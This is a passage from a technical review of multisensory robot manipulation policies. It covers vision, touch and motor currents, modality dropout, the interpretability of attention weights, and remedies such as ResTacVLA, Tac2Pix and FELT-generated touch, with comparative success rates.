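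The robot's movements provide further evidence. When a blind plan arrived, the arm commands jumped about 3.1 times as much as usual with standard training and 2.3 times as much with targeted dropout.

Targeted dropout may reduce precision. With working cameras, the robot trained this way failed to grasp the zip's tab in all five attempts, whereas the standard policy closed the zip three times. A difference like that would arise by chance in about one in six experiments, and Shikada and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

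Motor currents can show that a gripper is holding a plug, but not where a zip's tab is. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) found a similar limit by erasing either the robot or the objects from one camera view. When the robot was erased, proprioception made up for some of the missing information. When the objects were erased from the wrist view, the policies did not compensate well, even though another camera still showed the objects. The Fujitsu policy probably coped with missing images because the next plan usually had images again. Shikada and colleagues did not test a longer loss. They removed images by setting the tokens to zero, as in training, so a camera that freezes on an old picture would be a different test.

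The strangest result is that random dropout succeeded only 4 times in 30, even though the cameras were working. It selected vision in a third of the steps, compared with 51% for targeted dropout, so the loss of images in training can't easily explain the failure. It selected the instruction far more often, in a third of the steps compared with 5%. Random dropout also lacked the entropy term, so, as Shikada and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show that targeting the dominant sense made the difference. They didn't test random dropout with vision loss, so its robustness is unknown.

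### Do attention weights measure dependence?

At the end of targeted training, the attention shares were 29% for language, 37% for vision and 34% for motor currents. With random dropout, 95% went to vision. Shikada and colleagues interpret these shares as a measure of dependence on each input, but the entropy term directly rewards even shares, and it had already produced the 29/37/34 split before any dropout began.

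A policy can also attend heavily to a sense without using it much. An attention layer multiplies each token's content, another list of numbers, by its attention weight and adds up the results. If the motor currents get a weight of 0.34 but their content has a size of 0.1, they contribute 0.034. Images with a weight of 0.37 and content of size 10 contribute 3.7. During training, the policy could therefore earn the entropy reward by directing attention to tokens whose content is close to zero.

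Researchers who work on text have argued about this problem for years. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts and compared each word's attention weight with how much the output changed when they removed the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order. They could also often move the attention to entirely different words with almost no change in the output.

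The weights were a better guide in simple networks that processed each word separately. In the other networks, a word's list of numbers already contained information from the words around it. The Fujitsu policy similarly mixes image and language tokens in an earlier part of the network, so some of the 29% for language may be attention to visual information.

Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded more mildly, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a fail-safe indicator. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a reply to Jain and Wallace that found the substituted weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. All of these findings concern text networks, most of them older and smaller than a robot policy. They are a reason to check the attention shares, but they don't show that the shares are wrong.

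The better evidence comes from changing a sense and observing what the robot does. The survey *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) recommends removing, delaying or replacing the touch signal. The 15 successes with vision loss are evidence of this kind. Shikada and colleagues could also remove the motor currents from the policy's input to find out whether it uses them.

Chen and colleagues added random noise to one sense at a time and measured how much the planned movements changed. In their own policy, described below, vision had the larger effect at first, and the effect of touch rose sharply once the gripper was inside the bag. This test shows whether a sense affects the movements, but not whether it improves them, so even the policy that succeeded 5% of the time might have been very sensitive to touch.

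### A blocked camera can get in the way

*ManiFeel* (Luu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that used vision, touch or both on six simulated tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot worked inside a closed container while its camera stayed outside. Every policy also received the position of the robot's hand. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Vision | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
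| Picking out a golf ball in dim light | 30.3 | 39.0 | 60.8 |
| Finding a battery in a closed container | 42.9 | 63.5 | 55.6 |
| Inserting a peg in a closed container | 29.3 | 38.7 | 31.6 |
| Inserting a USB plug | 51.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |
| Inserting a power plug | 52.3 | 22.5 | 55.1 |
| Assembling gears | 43.7 | 0.6 | 22.0 |

Inside the container, touch alone beat touch and camera combined by about 8 and 7 percentage points. Luu and colleagues conclude that the blocked camera added uninformative signals that made learning harder. Each figure averages 1,500 attempts from only three training runs per policy, so the results are less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The reported spread was about 3 points for the battery and 2 for the peg.

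Under the classical formula, a useless camera does no harm because its weight is close to zero. A learned policy could also do as well as a touch-only policy by ignoring the picture, but it has to learn to ignore it from a limited number of demonstrations. If the picture still shows part of the arm, it will change as the demonstrator moves and so appear useful. A similar difficulty might explain why a wrist camera seemed to hurt some of the Toyota policies that already had touch.

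The camera-only policy found the battery 42.9% of the time, although it could not see inside the container. It may have learned a hand sweep that often reaches the battery by chance. Finding a hidden object therefore doesn't prove that the robot sensed where the object was.

Gear assembly shows the reverse problem, since adding touch to vision halved the success rate. Touch was the less useful sense there, as it almost never worked alone. Using a touch encoder pretrained on other data raised the combined policy's success rate by a little over 12 points, but vision alone still did better. In dim light, where each sense supplied part of the information needed, the combination was clearly the best. A designer who plans to simply combine the senses should therefore also train a policy on each one separately, to check that the combination beats both.

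### Changing how touch enters the policy

Several teams have tried to keep touch useful by changing how the policy receives it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling the Unexpected*, built ResTacVLA, which gives the policy only the part of touch that the camera did not predict. A network uses the wrist camera's image to predict the touch features, along with a standard deviation s for the prediction. The system subtracts the prediction from the real reading and matches the difference to an entry in a learned list of typical contact events. It then computes a gate g between 0 and 1 from s, and the policy receives

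g × (contact event) + (1 − g) × (a fixed "no contact" signal).

Zhang and colleagues call this a surprise-aware gate, but it responds to how uncertain the prediction is, before any comparison with the real reading. If the prediction from an image is confident but wrong, as when foam looks like a solid block, the gate could stay nearly closed just when touch is most surprising. In a successful attempt to screw in a light bulb, the gate stayed near zero during the approach and opened as contact began.

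They report an average success rate of 62.8%, compared with 28.2% for vision alone and 23.2% with a simple touch encoder. These averages count lining up the object as a separate success for three of the five tasks. If only completed tasks are counted, the figures are 58.4%, 22.9% and 19.5%. By that count, a pretrained touch encoder without the gate achieved 39.5%, so a better encoder alone gave nearly half of the improvement over vision.

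Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system on two of the tasks. Keeping the gate always open lowered success from 60.0% to 46.7%. Using the raw differences instead of the list of contact events lowered it further, to 33.3%. The gate seems to have helped, but less than simplifying the touch signal did.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train separate policies for vision and touch, so that touch doesn't have to compete with images during training. Each policy gives a probability for every possible movement a, and the robot combines them as

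p(a) ∝ p_vision(a)^w × p_touch(a)^(1 − w),

where a further network learns the weight w. If both probabilities were bell curves, the best movement would be an average of the two proposals, weighted by w/v for vision and (1 − w)/v for touch, each with its own variance v. The weighting by 1/variance from the classical argument returns in this way, and a policy with no clear preference has little influence. This may be why the reliance on touch rose inside the bag, even though Chen and colleagues describe the learned weights as fixed while the robot runs.

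The method succeeded 65% of the time with the marker and 75% of the time when turning a spoon in the gripper. In simulations that combined several kinds of visual input, joining the features succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 61% for separate policies with equal weights and 66% for separate policies with learned weights. About half of the benefit may have come from separating the policies and half from learning the weights. However, separate policies can't easily learn a pattern that appears only when two senses are combined. For example, the robot that let a screwdriver swing in its grip seemed to need touch and sound together.

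*Tac2Pix* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the touch readings into the camera image. The software uses the joint angles to locate each touch sensor on a robot hand, and the camera's calibration to find the pixel where that sensor should appear. It draws a spot there, larger and brighter for a stronger force, and adds the result to the image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. The network's weights for the new channel start at zero, so at first the network works exactly like the pretrained image network. Average success on a simulated task was 64.9% with the weights starting at zero and 35.6% without.

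The researchers trained the policies on clear images, then covered the relevant part of the image with a black mask during three real tasks. Tac2Pix succeeded in 31 of 60 attempts, compared with 6 for vision alone and 15 for the best other method of adding touch. With a clear view, the figures were 40, 34 and 21 respectively.

When a person physically blocked the camera, Tac2Pix had a smaller advantage, succeeding 31.7% of the time compared with 25.0% for vision alone in a repeat of one task with three training runs. The method also needs accurate calibration. In simulation with a masked view, shifting the touch spots by 25 pixels lowered success from 52.1% to 27.3%, so a bumped camera stand could remove much of the benefit.

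The table compares the remedies with vision alone and with a simple way of adding touch.

| Method and test | Vision only | Touch added simply | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResTacVLA, five completed tasks | 22.9% | 19.5% | 58.4% |
| Separate policies, marker in a bag | 35% | 5% | 65% |
| Separate policies, turning a spoon | 67% | 21% | 75% |
| Tac2Pix, three tasks with a masked view | 10.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |

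These results can't show how the methods rank, because the robots, sensors and tasks all differ. Each team also built the simple version it compared its method with, and had less reason to perfect that version than its own method. The Toyota result suggests that a carefully trained simple version can be much stronger than those in the table.

Other designs set part of the weighting by hand. *Tactile-WAM* (2026) increases the policy's attention to touch by a fixed rule whenever the measured contact force exceeds a threshold. *AT-VLA* (2026) uses touch only when a gate opens, and it gained a further 11% by processing touch at a different rate from the images, which let it react faster. *DexTacWAM* (2026) trains the model to predict finger forces, which encourages it to use touch even where the images are enough to predict the movement.

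Touch can also be added at a later stage. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 53 methods that use touch or force, some of which first plan a movement and then refine it with contact feedback. OmniTacTune follows this approach by adding touch corrections to an unchanged vision policy, so the senses don't compete during the original training.

### Touch generated from images

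If adding touch improves a policy, the sensor may have supplied new information, or the touch data may have helped the network learn. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate these explanations in *FELT*. They trained a network to generate pressure maps from images alone, using 2.6 million pairs of wrist-camera images and pressure maps recorded with a hand-held gripper. They then gave a robot's policy either the generated maps or the internal features the network uses to produce them.

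The generated signals can't contain information about the scene that the image lacks. If two situations produce the same image, they also produce the same generated touch. Any improvement must therefore come from what the network learned earlier about how contact looks.

Li and colleagues ran each version 40 times on each of four tasks. They mixed the order of the versions so that changes in the set-up or in how people reset the scene would not favour any one version.

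| Added to the camera images | Tube | Cups | Eraser | Peg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0% | 27.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| General image features | 37.5% | 22.5% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 43.8% |
| Real touch | 52.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 63.1% |
| Generated pressure maps | 40.0% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 56.3% |
| Features from the generator | 55.0% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 64.4% |

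The generator's features helped as much as a real sensor. General image features did not help, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the policy more numbers. However, Li and colleagues kept training part of the generator on each task while the general image network stayed fixed, so some of the difference may come from that extra training.

On these tasks, then, a robot could get the whole improvement without new information from its fingers. But the real sensor may have helped for a different reason. In a separate test, on all four tasks, the generator's features were better for predicting where the hand would move next, and the real readings were better for estimating the strength of contact. When Li and colleagues gave generated maps to policies trained with real touch, average success fell from 63.1% to 55.0%. That suggests the policies used something in the real readings that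 the generated maps lacked, although chance could produce such a drop in about one experiment in seven.

A useful experiment would give one policy both real touch and the generator's features. If success rose well above 64%, each would be contributing something the other doesn't. The experiment should also include tasks where the camera can't show the answer. Li and colleagues expect their method to fail when something hides most of the contact, or when a property leaves no visible trace. The method would generate the same touch signal for a full milk carton as for an empty one.
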